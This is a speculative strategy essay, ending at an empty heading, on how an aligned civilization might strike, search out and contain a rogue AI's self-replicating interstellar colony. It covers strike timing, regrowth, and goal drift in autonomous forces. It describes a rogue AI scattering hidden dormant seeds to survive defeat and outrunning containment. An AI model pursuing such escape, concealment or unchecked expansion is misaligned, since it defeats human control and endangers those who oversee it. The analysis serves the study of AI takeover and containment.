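Suppose the aligned side holds stars 5, 8 and 12 light-years from the colony and fires a thousand projectiles from each at 90% of light speed. The projectiles should all arrive at once, because the colony's lasers can deflect only a limited number at a time. If the lasers can deflect a thousand an hour, they can stop all three volleys when these arrive on different days, but two thirds of the projectiles get through when all three arrive in the same hour.

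The farthest star has to fire first. If it fires in year 0, the campaign runs like this:

| Distance from the colony | Fires in year | Projectiles hit in year | Learns the result in year | Wait after firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 light-years | 0 | 13.3 | 25.3 | 25.3 years |
| 8 light-years | 4.4 | 13.3 | 21.3 | 16.9 years |
| 5 light-years | 7.8 | 13.3 | 18.3 | 10.6 years |

The wait is d/v + d years, where d is the distance in light-years and v is the projectile's speed as a fraction of light speed. By the time the projectiles hit, the last image the launchers at each star had when they fired is also d/v + d years old. For the farthest star, that is 25.3 years. If the colony is younger than that at impact, the launchers there have to fire before they can see it, relying on what they know about where the rogue's probe was going.

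The three stars also have to agree on a date long in advance. The nearest star fires 7.8 years after the farthest, but the two could be 7 to 17 light-years apart. A message sent with the first shots would reach the nearest star in time only if the two stars lie within about 25 degrees of each other in the colony's sky. If they are on opposite sides of the colony and the nearest star gives the order, it has to do so 17 years before the first launch and 30 years before impact. To arrive within a minute of the planned time, projectiles from the farthest star must also keep their average speed accurate to one part in seven million.

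### How thorough does the first strike have to be?

Whatever survives a first strike can rebuild while the attackers wait for news. Attackers at the nearest star see the damage five years after impact, and any projectiles they fire in response take another 5.6 years to arrive, so the second strike lands 10.6 years after the first. In that time, an industry that doubles once a year grows about 1,500-fold, if it doesn't run out of material or sunlight. At that rate, unless the first strike destroys more than 99.93% of the colony's industry, that industry will be at least as large as before when the second one hits.

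A second strike from all three stars has to wait until the results of the first are visible from the farthest one. It then comes 25.3 years after the first, by which time the survivors could have grown 42 million-fold.

How far the colony recovers between strikes depends on how quickly its industry doubles. If doubling takes five years, the surviving industry grows only about fourfold in the 10.6 years before a second strike from the nearest star, so destroying 77% of it is enough to keep the colony below its old size. If doubling takes one month, a single surviving one-tonne machine could rebuild a full swarm in that time.

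Korhonen makes a similar argument about human survivors, calculating that 5,000 people growing by 1% a year could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. This would actually take about 1,400 years at 1%, or about 700 at 2%. An industry that doubles every year could grow by the same factor in about 20 years.

Korhonen also estimates how likely an attacker is to suffer retaliation. To escape it, the attacker must identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and avoid provoking anyone else. Even if the attacker is 95% sure of each, the chance of a counterattack is 18.5%, and at 90% it is 34%. If the rogue AI has no other colonies or allies, the last condition no longer applies, and the risk at 95% falls to about 14%. But an attacker relying on 25-year-old information about a fast-growing colony has little reason to be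 95% sure that it has identified every important target.

The surprise that *Colder Wars* relies on could well decide the first hours of the war. But an attacker fighting self-replicating machines also needs to know what survived, and it can't find out until light from the battle reaches it.

### Firing without waiting for news

The attackers can reduce the colony's regrowth by firing again before they know what the first strike did. Millidge expects an attacking galaxy to keep "firing blindly" for millions of years. Between neighboring stars, the blind period would last only a decade or two.

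If each strike leaves a fraction s of the industry working, strikes arrive every I years, and the industry doubles every T years, then the colony shrinks only if

s × 2^(I/T) < 1.

| Time between strikes | Share each must destroy if industry doubles yearly | Share each must destroy if industry doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 50% |
| 1 year | 50% | 99.98% |
| 10.6 years | 99.93% | Practically everything |

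Frequent strikes can therefore be much less thorough, but they use a lot of ammunition. An attacker five light-years away that fires every month will have fired 127 volleys before it sees what the first one did. About 60 of them will have arrived, and some may have hit only wreckage or decoys. Korhonen suggests that a wary civilization might build decoys to draw out hostile neighbors, and a colony under fire could use empty, heated shells in a similar way.

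The later volleys could adjust their aim using light from the first impacts. If a second volley follows the first by a year at 90% of light speed, it receives that light about six months before it arrives. A sideways speed of nine kilometers per second would then be enough to shift its aim by 1 AU. The projectiles would have to select new targets autonomously, because light from the first impacts would not yet have reached home.

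A telescope near the colony could take sharper pictures, but it would not shorten the delay for anyone at home, because its signals would travel no faster than the light that already reaches them. To respond sooner, the aligned side also needs weapons near the colony and someone or something there authorized to fire them.

A force waiting a tenth of a light-year away could fire at 90% of light speed, see the result and hit the colony again 77 days after the first impact. An industry that doubles once a year would grow only 16% in that time. But the force would need its own fuel or a beam of energy from home, because almost no sunlight reaches that distance. Korhonen considers automated sentinels that stay in the target system, but warns that they would make the attack more expensive, complicated and uncertain.

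### Would distant forces keep the same goals?

A force that cannot wait for orders has to decide for itself when to stop firing and what to do if the colony offers to surrender. The civilization that sent it has to trust that the force's goals won't change during decades alone.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI systems could preserve even complicated goals for millions of years. The easier part is keeping the record of those goals intact. A system can store several copies of each bit and use the majority value. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of nine about once in 80 million. The same method can protect computation if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer.

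Error correction keeps stored data accurate, but a system's goals could still change as it correctly processes new information, and this is harder to prevent. A mind's goals may be hard to separate from the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be. The concepts that define a goal might also change meaning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less confident about this part of their argument, though they think an institution could probably prevent any drift it wanted to prevent.

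Like MacAskill, they suggest going back to the original version of the mind, in their case by waking fresh copies of it for important decisions. Several copies could hear the evidence in different orders, to check whether they reach the same conclusion. Copies that have learned little could supervise those that have learned more. A central authority could interpret unclear goals, but a force 12 light-years from home would wait 24 years for an answer, so it would have to carry copies of the original mind and ask them instead.

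Copies of a mind that cares mostly about itself may not cooperate. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that copies of a human brain might come into conflict because each would want its own happiness. A military force of copies would need a goal they could all share, even when some had to be sacrificed. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* argues that evolutionary pressures would favor groups of emulated human brains whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. The argument seems at least as plausible for machines designed to cooperate.

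Jordan Stone is more pessimistic, and expects star systems to develop different values and cultures because communication between them is so difficult. Stone thinks this could lead to war. Human history supports this, but human societies can't consult an exact copy of their founders. The risk of drift also grows with the number of separate forces. If each has an independent 1% chance of drifting during the campaign, the chance that at least one drifts is 3% for three forces and 63% for a hundred.

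War makes it harder to keep goals fixed. *AGI and Lock-in* mostly considers an institution with no serious rivals, which could halt technological progress or avoid any argument that unsettled its systems. A force at war has to keep up with the enemy's inventions, and the enemy may send it messages designed to change its goals. A majority vote among the AI's copies would be little protection, since the same message might persuade every copy that read it. Millidge leaves this out by assuming a fairly unified AI with constant error correction.

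The aligned side may also object morally to some of these methods. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that repeatedly resetting minds, or putting them through some kinds of tests, would raise severe ethical problems if done to humans, and that AI systems might deserve moral consideration too. A rogue AI could use the same methods without hesitation. Still, outdated information seems a more serious problem than changing goals for three machine forces fighting for a few decades.

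### When the rogue AI holds several stars

If the rogue AI has spread to several stars, it suffers the same delays. Even if all its copies had the same goals, they might be unable to act together. If two of its stars are five light-years apart, a call for help takes five years, and ships traveling at half the speed of light take ten more to arrive. Korhonen expects alliances between distant civilizations to fail against a surprise attack because help would likewise come too late.

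Delay also makes it easier to surprise colonies around several stars than a single swarm around one. In a swarm at Earth's distance from its star, a warning of the first hit can reach every other part in about 17 minutes. If two of the rogue's stars are five light-years apart, the aligned side can hit the second almost five years after the first, before any warning arrives.

The aligned side could therefore try to defeat the rogue AI's stars one at a time. Suppose each side holds five equal stars. If the aligned side concentrates everything on one enemy star, it has the 5-to-1 advantage in resources that an attacker needs by Stone's lower estimate. By Stone's higher estimate of 20 to 1, this would fail, because each star could defend itself without help from the others.

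If the aligned side concentrated all its resources on one star, it would leave its own stars exposed. The rogue's colonies around other stars might have standing orders to attack on a certain date, or whenever they see particular preparations. *Colder Wars* describes a fleet that waits in deep space, listens for a regular signal from its home star, and sets off to take revenge if the signal stops. A rogue AI could leave such a fleet outside each of its systems, so the aligned side might win the star and then be attacked years later by ships it had never seen. A broken transmitter could also trigger the attack by accident.

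## Could every surviving replicator be found and destroyed?

Destroying the colony's weapons and factories ends the war only if nothing left behind can copy itself, because one working replicator with available material and energy can rebuild the colony. A rogue AI that expects to lose therefore has good reason to scatter dormant replicators, or seeds, while it still can. They would take very little of its resources. If each seed weighed 30 grams, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume for a replicator, a million would weigh 30 tonnes.

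### Where seeds could hide

Our Solar System gives an idea of how many hiding places another system might have. Astronomers estimate that the main asteroid belt holds between one and two million bodies over a kilometer across, and about 25 million over 100 meters across. Far beyond the planets is the Oort cloud, a shell of comets that may extend 100,000 AU from the Sun, more than a third of the way to Proxima Centauri (an AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun). Nobody has seen the cloud directly, and estimates of its population range from a hundred billion comets to more than a trillion. If it extends that far, it fills a volume about 37 billion times as large as the space inside Neptune's orbit, and even a trillion comets would be about 16 AU apart on average.

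A seed could hide in open space instead of in a comet. Wiblin calls the emptiness of space a huge asset to any defender that spreads out and moves at random, and a 30-gram machine drifting between the stars would be much harder to find than a habitat.

But seeds can only be as far away as they have had time to travel. At 100 kilometers per second, a seed covers about 21 AU a year, so after ten years it would be 210 AU out, and it would need most of a century to reach even the inner comet cloud. At 1% of light speed it would get there in about three years, but it would have to brake to stay there. A civilization that arrives early therefore has a smaller region to search and faces a smaller colony.

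### What gives a machine away

Working industry gives off heat. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026), the starlight a swarm absorbs plus any energy it generates equals the heat it radiates plus any energy that leaves in other forms, such as a laser beam. Scattering the machines doesn't reduce the total energy they give off.

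How easily a searcher could notice a small factory depends on its location. Suppose a one-megawatt fusion plant sits inside a dark rock one kilometer across, and its heat escapes evenly through the surface.

| Distance from a Sun-like star | Sunlight the rock absorbs | Surface temperature without the plant | With the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 AU (asteroid belt) | 150 megawatts | 169.4 K | 169.7 K |
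| 40 AU (beyond Neptune) | 0.7 megawatts | 44 K | 55 K |
| 10,000 AU (comet cloud) | 11 watts | under 10 K | 49 K |

In the asteroid belt, the plant would warm the rock by only 0.3 degrees, so a searcher could easily miss it. In the comet cloud, it would make the rock glow far more brightly than its neighbors, but from 10,000 AU away the glow would be about a billion times too faint for Herschel, a large infrared space telescope. A search of the comets would therefore need sensors out among them.

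A plant that runs on sunlight gives off no extra heat, because the dark rock would have absorbed the same light anyway. But it would need about 16,000 square meters of collectors on the surface, which a passing craft could spot.

A buried plant could also delay the signal by storing heat in the rock. If it spread the heat evenly, one megawatt would warm a kilometer-wide asteroid by roughly a twentieth of a degree a year. This only works while the plant stays small, because after ten doublings the rock would warm by about 50 degrees a year.

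A dormant seed avoids all these problems. It settles to the temperature of the rock around it and might need only a thousandth of a watt to run a clock. The comet cloud is therefore an excellent hiding place for dormant seeds, but it is poorly suited to growth because it has almost no sunlight and any working machine stands out.

### What telescopes can see from another star

Astronomers already look for Dyson swarms by their heat. The most thorough search of individual stars is Project Hephaistos, at Uppsala University in Sweden. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) started with about five million stars within 980 light-years. The team compared the roughly 320,000 that had suitable infrared measurements with 220,745 models of stars inside partial swarms. Seven red dwarfs remained after excluding young stars, stars in dusty regions and stars with poor data.

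Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the seven stars looked like ordinary red dwarfs and could not explain their extra infrared light. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, have since used the James Webb Space Telescope to trace the extra light from two of them to distant galaxies that happen to appear about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from the stars. The older infrared survey could not separate the galaxies from the stars because it blurred together everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds.

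If all seven are false alarms, *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) calculates with 95% confidence that fewer than about one star in 1.5 million has a detectable swarm. It stresses that, to be detectable, a swarm must be intact and absorb a substantial share of its star's light. Suazo and colleagues modeled only swarms that captured at least 10% of the light and had temperatures between 100 and 700 K. A colony that doubles steadily reaches 10% only three or four doublings before it is complete, so a search like this would give very late warning.

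A cold colony could grow large and still go undetected. Korn and colleagues mention a ring of debris at 30 to 50 K around the red dwarf GJ 581, about 20 light-years away. The ring gives off about a ten-thousandth as much light as the star, too little for the older survey to detect, but still about 25 million times the power humanity uses. The Herschel space telescope did find the ring, which is a reason to expect that an aligned civilization watching one nearby star with purpose-built telescopes would do far better than today's surveys of millions of stars.

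After a battle, though, wreckage would make surviving machines harder to detect. In Suazo and colleagues' model, a partial swarm looks identical to a thin disk of dust. Debris that intercepted 1% of a Sun-like star's light would glow about four million billion times as brightly as a one-gigawatt factory hidden in it. Dust also complicates searches of whole galaxies. Curtis and colleagues can detect swarms that use 4% to 5% of the starlight in galaxies where few new stars are forming, and they found none in their sample of 129, but dusty galaxies are harder to search. None of these methods could confirm from another star that the colony was dead, so the aligned side would have to send searchers.

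### The odds of finding every seed

Searchers can be extremely good at finding individual seeds and still miss one. If they find each of N seeds independently with probability p, they find them all with probability p^N.

| Chance of finding each seed | All of 100 seeds | All of 1,000 seeds | All of 10,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
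| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the rogue AI makes ten times as many seeds, the searchers must cut their miss rate tenfold to keep the same odds of finding every one. The AI can easily make more 30-gram seeds, but it is hard for the searchers to cut their miss rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand across millions of asteroids.

Repeated searches help greatly if their misses are independent. When each sweep finds 90% of the remaining seeds, five sweeps have about a 99% chance of clearing a thousand. But if the first sweep misses a seed because it lies under 50 meters of rock, the next four will probably miss it too. If each seed has a 1% chance of being somewhere the searchers' instruments can't reach, about ten of the thousand will survive any number of sweeps.

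The searchers also won't know how many seeds there were. They could estimate the number by running two different kinds of search at once and comparing the results. If each finds 900 seeds and 810 appear on both lists, the total is probably about 1,000. This estimate leaves out any seeds that neither method could ever detect.

The odds might be better than the table suggests if the seeds share a weakness. Captured records could list their positions, or one flaw in the design could reveal them all. But a careful rogue AI would keep no list and would vary the designs. I would not expect the aligned side to destroy every seed by searching alone, unless it arrived before the colony had scattered many of them.

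### What runaway replicators on Earth can teach

The closest study of how to find and stop self-copying machines concerns Earth. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas 2000) considers microscopic robots that turn living things into copies of themselves, a danger known as gray goo. The smallest plausible robot might copy itself in 100 seconds, and in theory its descendants could consume all life on Earth in about three hours.

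The heat that replicators release as they multiply would expose them. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of robots releases about 100 megajoules, close to Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for mining and processing Mercury. Robots that grew slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere, and faster ones would be easier to notice. Robots on the sea floor would become detectable once their total mass worldwide reached about 20,000 tonnes, before they had used a billionth of the carbon available there. Slower growth could escape heat sensors but would take many years, and defenders could find the robots by taking samples.

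Freitas also considers robots that multiply in secret and attack only when there are enough of them. While the robots are still multiplying, the defenders have three advantages. They can place their own machines in advance, those machines don't have to spend effort copying themselves, and breaking a complex machine takes fewer resources than building one. Once the attack begins, only the first advantage still applies in full. By the same reasoning, it is better to catch a seed soon after it becomes active.

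Even on a single planet, replicators could survive a cleanup in small refuges. Freitas designs a fleet of flying robots that could filter the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours, but he calculates that the world's insects might still hold 10^16 replicators in their airways. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, concludes that countermeasures should be feasible but will take significant effort.

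The comparison with Earth fails in three ways. Freitas's defenders already live on the planet and can station guards everywhere beforehand, while the aligned side enters a system the rogue AI has had to itself. Replicators consuming Earth would warm it, whereas replicators around a star can shed most of their heat into space. Most importantly, Freitas's optimism depends on the replicators being active. A dormant seed consumes nothing and gives off no heat, so it can be found only by sampling, which might mean drilling into every asteroid.

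One of Freitas's points does favor the searchers. Ordinary rock contains very little usable energy. Its natural radioactivity supplies at most about a quarter of a millionth of a watt per cubic meter, so a one-megawatt factory would need the output of nearly 4,000 cubic kilometers of rock. A seed buried deep in a planet could wait there for a long time, but to grow it must bring fuel or come up for sunlight.

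### Guarding the system instead

The aligned civilization could instead occupy the system and destroy any replicator that becomes active. This requires far less certainty than eradication, because the guards can miss a dormant seed for centuries as long as they catch it soon after it starts to grow.

How often the civilization must check each asteroid depends on the replicators' doubling time. If a dormant one-tonne seed starts replicating just after an inspection, a year later it will weigh about 4,100 tonnes if it doubles every month, but only two tonnes if it doubles once a year. If an inspector needs a week for each asteroid, including travel, then checking all 25 million that are more than 100 meters across once a year would take about half a million inspectors. That is a small fleet for a civilization that can build a Dyson swarm.

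Freitas gives a rule for how many guards are needed to hold a growing population in check:

mass of guards ≥ mass of replicators × (time to find and destroy one / time it takes to copy itself)

If guards need a day to deal with a machine that copies itself in a month, they need only about a thirtieth of its mass. If they have to fly out from the inner system at 10% of light speed, they take 16 years to reach the edge of the comet cloud and need almost 200 times its mass. An alarm from there would also take 19 months to reach the inner system. Guards among the comets therefore have to be armed and able to act without orders, which again raises the worry that distant forces may not keep their goals.

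The civilization would have enough material and power to guard a trillion comets. One ten-kilogram guard on each would add up to ten billion tonnes, about the mass of an asteroid two kilometers across. At one watt each, the guards would use about a twentieth of humanity's present power. But getting them into place could take decades or centuries, and with so little sunlight they would need long-lasting fuel or beamed power.

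Closer to the star, a victor that already planned to turn the asteroid belt into solar collectors could inspect every piece as it worked, rather than only watching the belt. The whole belt weighs less than 1% as much as Mercury, and taking it apart at 90 megajoules per kilogram would use less than ten minutes of the Sun's output. The finished swarm of collectors would also block starlight from anything outside it, leaving only waste heat as a source of energy. Taking apart the comets would use about 80 days of the Sun's output if they weigh five times as much as Earth, but they are spread so thinly that the work could take thousands of years.

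The need to guard against surviving seeds has no obvious end. Suppose ten seeds survive and wake at random times over the next 10,000 years. The guards would face an outbreak every thousand years on average, and would have to be as ready for the last as for the first. Any civilization would be tempted to cut back during the long quiet periods, but it could never be sure from them that the danger had passed.

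If probes left for other stars before the colony fell, hunting for the last few seeds in this system would be worth much less. Guarding the system would still protect the star and stop hidden seeds from launching more probes. A probe that came back would face a prepared defender with a full swarm, so the aligned side would have the advantages the colony once had.

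## Could the rogue expansion be encircled or contained?

Guarding the colony's star does not stop probes that have already left. The aligned side could try to intercept them in flight, or it could reach their destination stars first and wait for them.

A cruising probe is nearly invisible. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a 30-gram replicator with a 20-kilogram braking rocket. If it flew at half the speed of light with a frontal area of 100 square centimeters, interstellar gas would heat it with at most about four watts. A telescope as large as Webb, as far from the probe as Earth is from the Sun, would collect about three photons a minute from that heat, and the probe would cover that distance in 17 minutes. A patrol would need telescopes that close together across several light-years.

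Braking makes the probe much easier to detect. If the rocket burns for a year, its exhaust carries about 200 megawatts, some fifty million times as much as the cruising glow, and points toward the destination. A guard already at the destination has the best view and the most time to respond. Guarding destinations also means watching far fewer places, because a sphere 10 light-years in radius typically contains only about fifteen stars.

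Occupying the stars would not stop every probe. A probe carrying fusion fuel could settle on a planet drifting between the stars, or among the distant comets of an occupied system. The colony would probably grow slowly, but it could launch more probes.

### Why a ring of guarded stars would leak

Suppose the aligned side occupies all of the roughly nineteen stars between 8 and 12 light-years from the colony. If each garrison can stop anything that passes within 1,000 AU of its star, together they block about one eighty-thousandth of the colony's sky. Nearly every probe aimed beyond these stars gets through and can settle at the first empty star on the far side.

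A deeper ring of occupied stars contains the rogue only if its depth exceeds the longest flight a probe can survive. If the rogue holds everything within 10 light-years of its colony and its probes can travel at most 50 light-years beyond that, the aligned side has to occupy about 3,400 stars. If the probes can travel 100 light-years, it has to occupy about 21,000. A dormant machine may have no such limit, so the aligned side has to plan on reaching new stars before the probes do for as long as any probe is still flying.

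### A race for the surrounding stars

In a race like this, what matters is the front speed, the average speed at which an expansion spreads, counting both travel and the stops to rebuild. Suppose the colony is 10 light-years from home, starts launching in year 30 and spreads with a front speed of half the speed of light. In year 40 the aligned side launches ships from home toward every star at 90% of light speed. The rogue reaches a star first if

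30 + s/0.5 < 40 + r/0.9

where s is the star's distance from the colony and r is its distance from home, both in light-years.

The rogue's territory is a closed, egg-shaped region of about 19,000 cubic light-years. Along the line from home through the colony, it extends from about 3 to 34 light-years from home. At roughly one star per 270 cubic light-years, it contains about 70 stars. Both sides reach the far end in year 77, and aligned ships reach every star beyond it before the rogue does.

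The aligned side needs little energy to do this if it has a swarm. About 600 stars lie within 34 light-years of home. Sending a one-tonne seed to each at 90% of light speed, and braking with fusion rockets, would take less than eight minutes of the Sun's output, ignoring losses. All the seeds would have to launch from home, because if the ships instead flew ten light-years at a time and spent ten years at each star building the next wave, the front would advance at only 47% of light speed and the rogue would stay ahead.

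This calculation lets aligned ships fly straight through rogue territory. If they have to go around it, the rogue has more time to spread behind the colony. Blair-Stahn (2012), in *A Geometric Perspective on First-Passage Competition*, studies two growths that block each other in this way and finds that the faster one will "wrap around" the slower. The slower growth ends up in a closed region edged partly by logarithmic spirals. As the faster side works its way around the colony, its distance from the colony grows according to

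distance = starting distance × e^(θ / √(k² − 1))

where θ is the angle it has gone around, in radians, and k is its front speed divided by the rogue's. In the example k is 1.8, and half a circuit multiplies the distance by about 8. If k were only 1.2, half a circuit would multiply it by 114. A small speed advantage therefore still closes the region, but only after the rogue has taken an enormous number of stars.

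| Aligned side launches in | Rogue territory, straight flights (light-years from home) | Stars in it | Rogue territory, with detours | Stars in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 30 | 6 to 23 | 8 | 6 to 29 | 11 |
| Year 40 | 3 to 34 | 70 | 3 to 54 | 130 |
| Year 50 | 0 to 45 | 280 | 0 to 92 | 850 |

Delay is very costly. In the last row, the rogue's front reaches home just as the aligned ships leave.

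### What if the rogue is just as fast?

If both fronts move at the same speed, the aligned side never encloses the rogue's region. With the same launch dates as before and both fronts moving at half the speed of light, the rogue gets three quarters of the sky as seen from home, out to any distance, and the aligned side gets the quarter facing away from the colony. At 90% of the speed of light, the aligned side gets only 5%, because the rogue travels farther during its ten-year head start.

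The rogue might be able to match the aligned side without better engines. A front speed of 50% of light speed could result from ships that fly at 90% but stop for about nine years after every ten light-years. If the rogue made each flight 100 light-years long instead, its front speed would rise to 83%, and its territory would extend to about 250 light-years from home even with straight flights. A single probe launched from the colony at 90% of light speed, directly away from home, would reach every star on its path 21 years before the aligned ships.

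The aligned side can't outpace a fast rogue by much, because neither can exceed the speed of light. If the rogue spreads at 99% of the speed of light and the aligned side at 99.9%, the aligned side finishes encircling the rogue's region about 2,200 light-years from home. Containment is therefore most promising while the colony lacks the resources or technology to launch fast probes over long distances, which is another reason to act when it is young.

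### Walls around a spreading fire

Mathematicians have studied containment as a firefighting problem. In Alberto Bressan's problem, a fire starts in a bounded part of an infinite plane and spreads at speed 1 in all directions. A builder can put up wall anywhere, adding a total length of at most λ per unit of time. The wall never burns or moves. The question is how large λ must be to enclose the fire.

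Any speed above 2 is enough. Bressan conjectures that speeds of 2 or less always fail, but nobody has proved it. *On the Minimum Speed for a Fire Blocking Problem* (Bressan and Talamini, 2026) proves that the builder fails at any speed up to about 1.626, leaving speeds from there to 2 unresolved.

They also give a simple argument for a slightly weaker limit. A fire of area A has an edge at least 2√(πA) long, since a circle has the shortest edge for its area. By time t the builder has at most λt of wall, so the fire spreads freely along the rest of the edge:

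growth in area ≥ 2√(πA) − λt

If λ is at most π/2 (about 1.57), this means the area keeps growing at least as fast as a circle whose radius grows at half the fire's normal speed.

Bressan and Talamini prove that no single closed wall can contain a fire on the full plane if it is built at a speed of 2 or less. A builder may do better by adding walls that the fire will eventually surround. *Geometric Firefighting in the Half-plane* (2019) considers a builder who must extend a horizontal barrier ahead of the fire. This takes a speed of 2 without other walls, but well-placed vertical walls delay the fire enough to reduce the required speed to 1.8772. The aligned side might likewise gain time from outposts it expects to lose.

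On a plane, the building speed required doesn't depend on the size of the fire when the builder starts. If a plan contains a small fire, doubling every length and time in it gives a plan that contains a fire twice as wide, with the same λ. In three-dimensional space, the same doubling quadruples the wall's area but only doubles the time available to build it, so a larger fire requires faster building.

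Develin and Hartke (2004), in *Fire Containment in Grids of Dimension Three and Higher*, prove a precise version of this on a grid. At each step, firefighters permanently protect a fixed number of cells, and then the fire spreads to every unprotected neighbor of a burning cell. On a flat square grid, protecting two cells per step is enough to contain any finite fire. On a three-dimensional grid, five per step is the minimum that can contain a fire that starts in one cell, but no fixed number can contain every finite fire. For example, ten per step can't contain a fire that starts as a certain triangular layer of 45 cells.

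The number of cells protected per step has to grow instead. *The Coarse Geometry of Hartnell's Firefighter Problem on Infinite Graphs* (Dyer, Martínez-Pedroza and Thorne, 2015) shows that in d dimensions it is enough for this number to grow in proportion to time raised to the power d − 2, if the constant is large enough. The firefighters essentially build a complete sphere far from the fire and finish it before the fire arrives. Develin and Hartke had conjectured that slower growth would fail against some fires, and Amir, Baldasso and Kozma proved this in *The firefighter problem on polynomial and intermediate growth groups* (2020). In three dimensions, the number must therefore grow at least in proportion to time.

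An aligned side that expands in all directions from home can meet that requirement. At 90% of light speed, its ships reach about four new stars a year when they are 10 light-years out and about 38 a year at 30 light-years, since the number grows with the square of the distance. A civilization that stopped expanding and assigned a fixed number of ships to containment would eventually fail if the rogue's territory was already large enough.

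Containment becomes easier again on the largest scales. The Milky Way's disk is only about 1,000 light-years thick, so an expansion much wider than that spreads almost as if on a plane, and builders working at a fixed rate could contain it. If the front moves at half the speed of light, Bressan's condition requires them to extend the wall by more than one light-year each year, through the full thickness of the disk. A wall ten light-years deep would have to include roughly forty new stars a year.

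These models favor the defenders in several ways. A wall can appear anywhere at once, and the builder always knows the current extent of the fire, while aligned ships would take years to arrive and would see only light that left its source years earlier. The fire also can't jump over a wall or break through it, whereas a probe can fly past a guarded star and an army can capture one. The models put the defenders at a disadvantage in one respect, because a burning cell can't be put out, while the aligned side may be able to retake stars.

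### When two growths compete

A model of two rival infections resembles the race more closely, because each side can grow only from places it already holds. Olle Häggström and Robin Pemantle introduced it in the 1990s. Each infected cell on an infinite grid infects its empty neighbors after random delays, at an average rate set by the type of infection. Once infected, a cell never switches type. Both types start from finite sets of cells, and neither set encloses the other.

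*The pleasures and pains of studying the two-type Richardson model* (Deijfen and Häggström, 2007) explains that if the two rates are equal, both types keep growing forever with positive probability. If the rates differ, *No coexistence in the two-type Richardson model* (Amir, Elboim and Kozma, 2026) proves that this has probability zero in two dimensions, so one side will enclose the other. The question is still open in three dimensions, the case that matters here. Earlier work ruled out lasting coexistence for all but a countable set of speed ratios, but it does not show that any particular ratio, such as 1.8, is outside that set.

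Even a complete proof for three dimensions wouldn't guarantee that the aligned civilization would win, because the slower type always has some chance of enclosing the faster one through a few lucky early moves. The theorem also puts no limit on how much territory the loser takes before it is enclosed, and a finite region could contain millions of stars.

The starting positions matter too. Suppose one type begins with a single cell and the other with a whole plane of cells in three-dimensional space. Deijfen and Häggström report that, at equal speeds, the single cell's descendants always die out eventually, but that they have a chance of growing forever if the other type begins with only a half-line of cells. An aligned side that held a very broad front might therefore only need to match the rogue's speed to contain it.

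An incomplete encirclement can also work. In Blair-Stahn's version without random delays, one growth starts at the tip of a cone and the other holds everything outside it. The growth inside escapes only if it can outrun its rival closing in from the sides, which takes more than twice the rival's speed when the cone's edge is 30 degrees from its central line. The aligned side could thus leave a gap and close it later, as long as the gap was narrow and the rogue wasn't much faster.

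The models don't include fighting. Each side spreads at a constant speed, only to neighboring cells, and never loses a cell it has occupied.

### Could other probes hunt them down?

Astronomers have considered hostile probes mainly as an explanation for why we see no alien probes. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that civilizations would choose not to build self-replicating probes, partly because copying errors could be dangerous. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some mutant probes might prey on others, since building from a dismantled probe could take less energy than building from raw material.

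Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tests the second idea with equations that ecologists use for animals. At each star, leaving out travel between stars, the numbers of prey R and hunters P change as follows:

change in R = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

change in P = ePR − mP

Here b is the rate at which prey multiply, K is the number of prey the star can support, d is how effectively hunters kill, e is how quickly kills turn into new hunters, and m is the rate at which hunters fail. With one of Forgan's sets of values, the prey population around a star that could support 20,000 settles at about 1,000. In a network of 500 stars, populations rise and fall over millions of years in some runs and level off in others, but large numbers of prey survive.

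The prey survive largely because the hunters depend on them. When prey become scarce, hunters stop multiplying and die off, and the prey recover. An aligned civilization could instead supply its hunters from its own factories. In the same equations, keeping more than about 450 hunters at a star at all times would wipe out the prey there, provided no more prey arrived from elsewhere.

Forgan's equations also make hunting easier than it would be in reality. They set the number of kills in proportion to the number of hunters times the number of prey, as if the two constantly met. A dormant seed inside an asteroid would avoid such encounters. The network also has no loops, so holding one star can cut off everything beyond it, whereas real probes could take another route.

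*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) criticizes some of Forgan's assumptions, including which terms belong in the equations, but agrees that predators don't explain the missing probes. In its model, predators arise from a copying error that stops them from recognizing their ancestors as their own kind. The aligned civilization would design its hunters deliberately and could give them a reliable way to identify one another.

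Hunters also have to catch their prey. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) repeats an objection by the computer scientist Keith Wiley that the prey are always moving outward at top speed, so hunters with the same top speed will struggle to reach them. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* adds that hunters lose time too when they stop to copy themselves. Hunters that stopped less often could overtake the prey in one direction, but there would be too few of them to cover the other directions.

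If prey double their numbers at every stop and hunters at every third stop, then after nine flights one prey probe has 512 descendants and one hunter has eight. Wiley's objection is convincing for a mutant that appears inside an expansion and starts chasing from behind, but it doesn't apply to faster ships from home that reach the empty stars first. Hunters would be most useful to the aligned side at stars it already holds, where they could destroy arriving probes.

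### How defense affects both removal and containment

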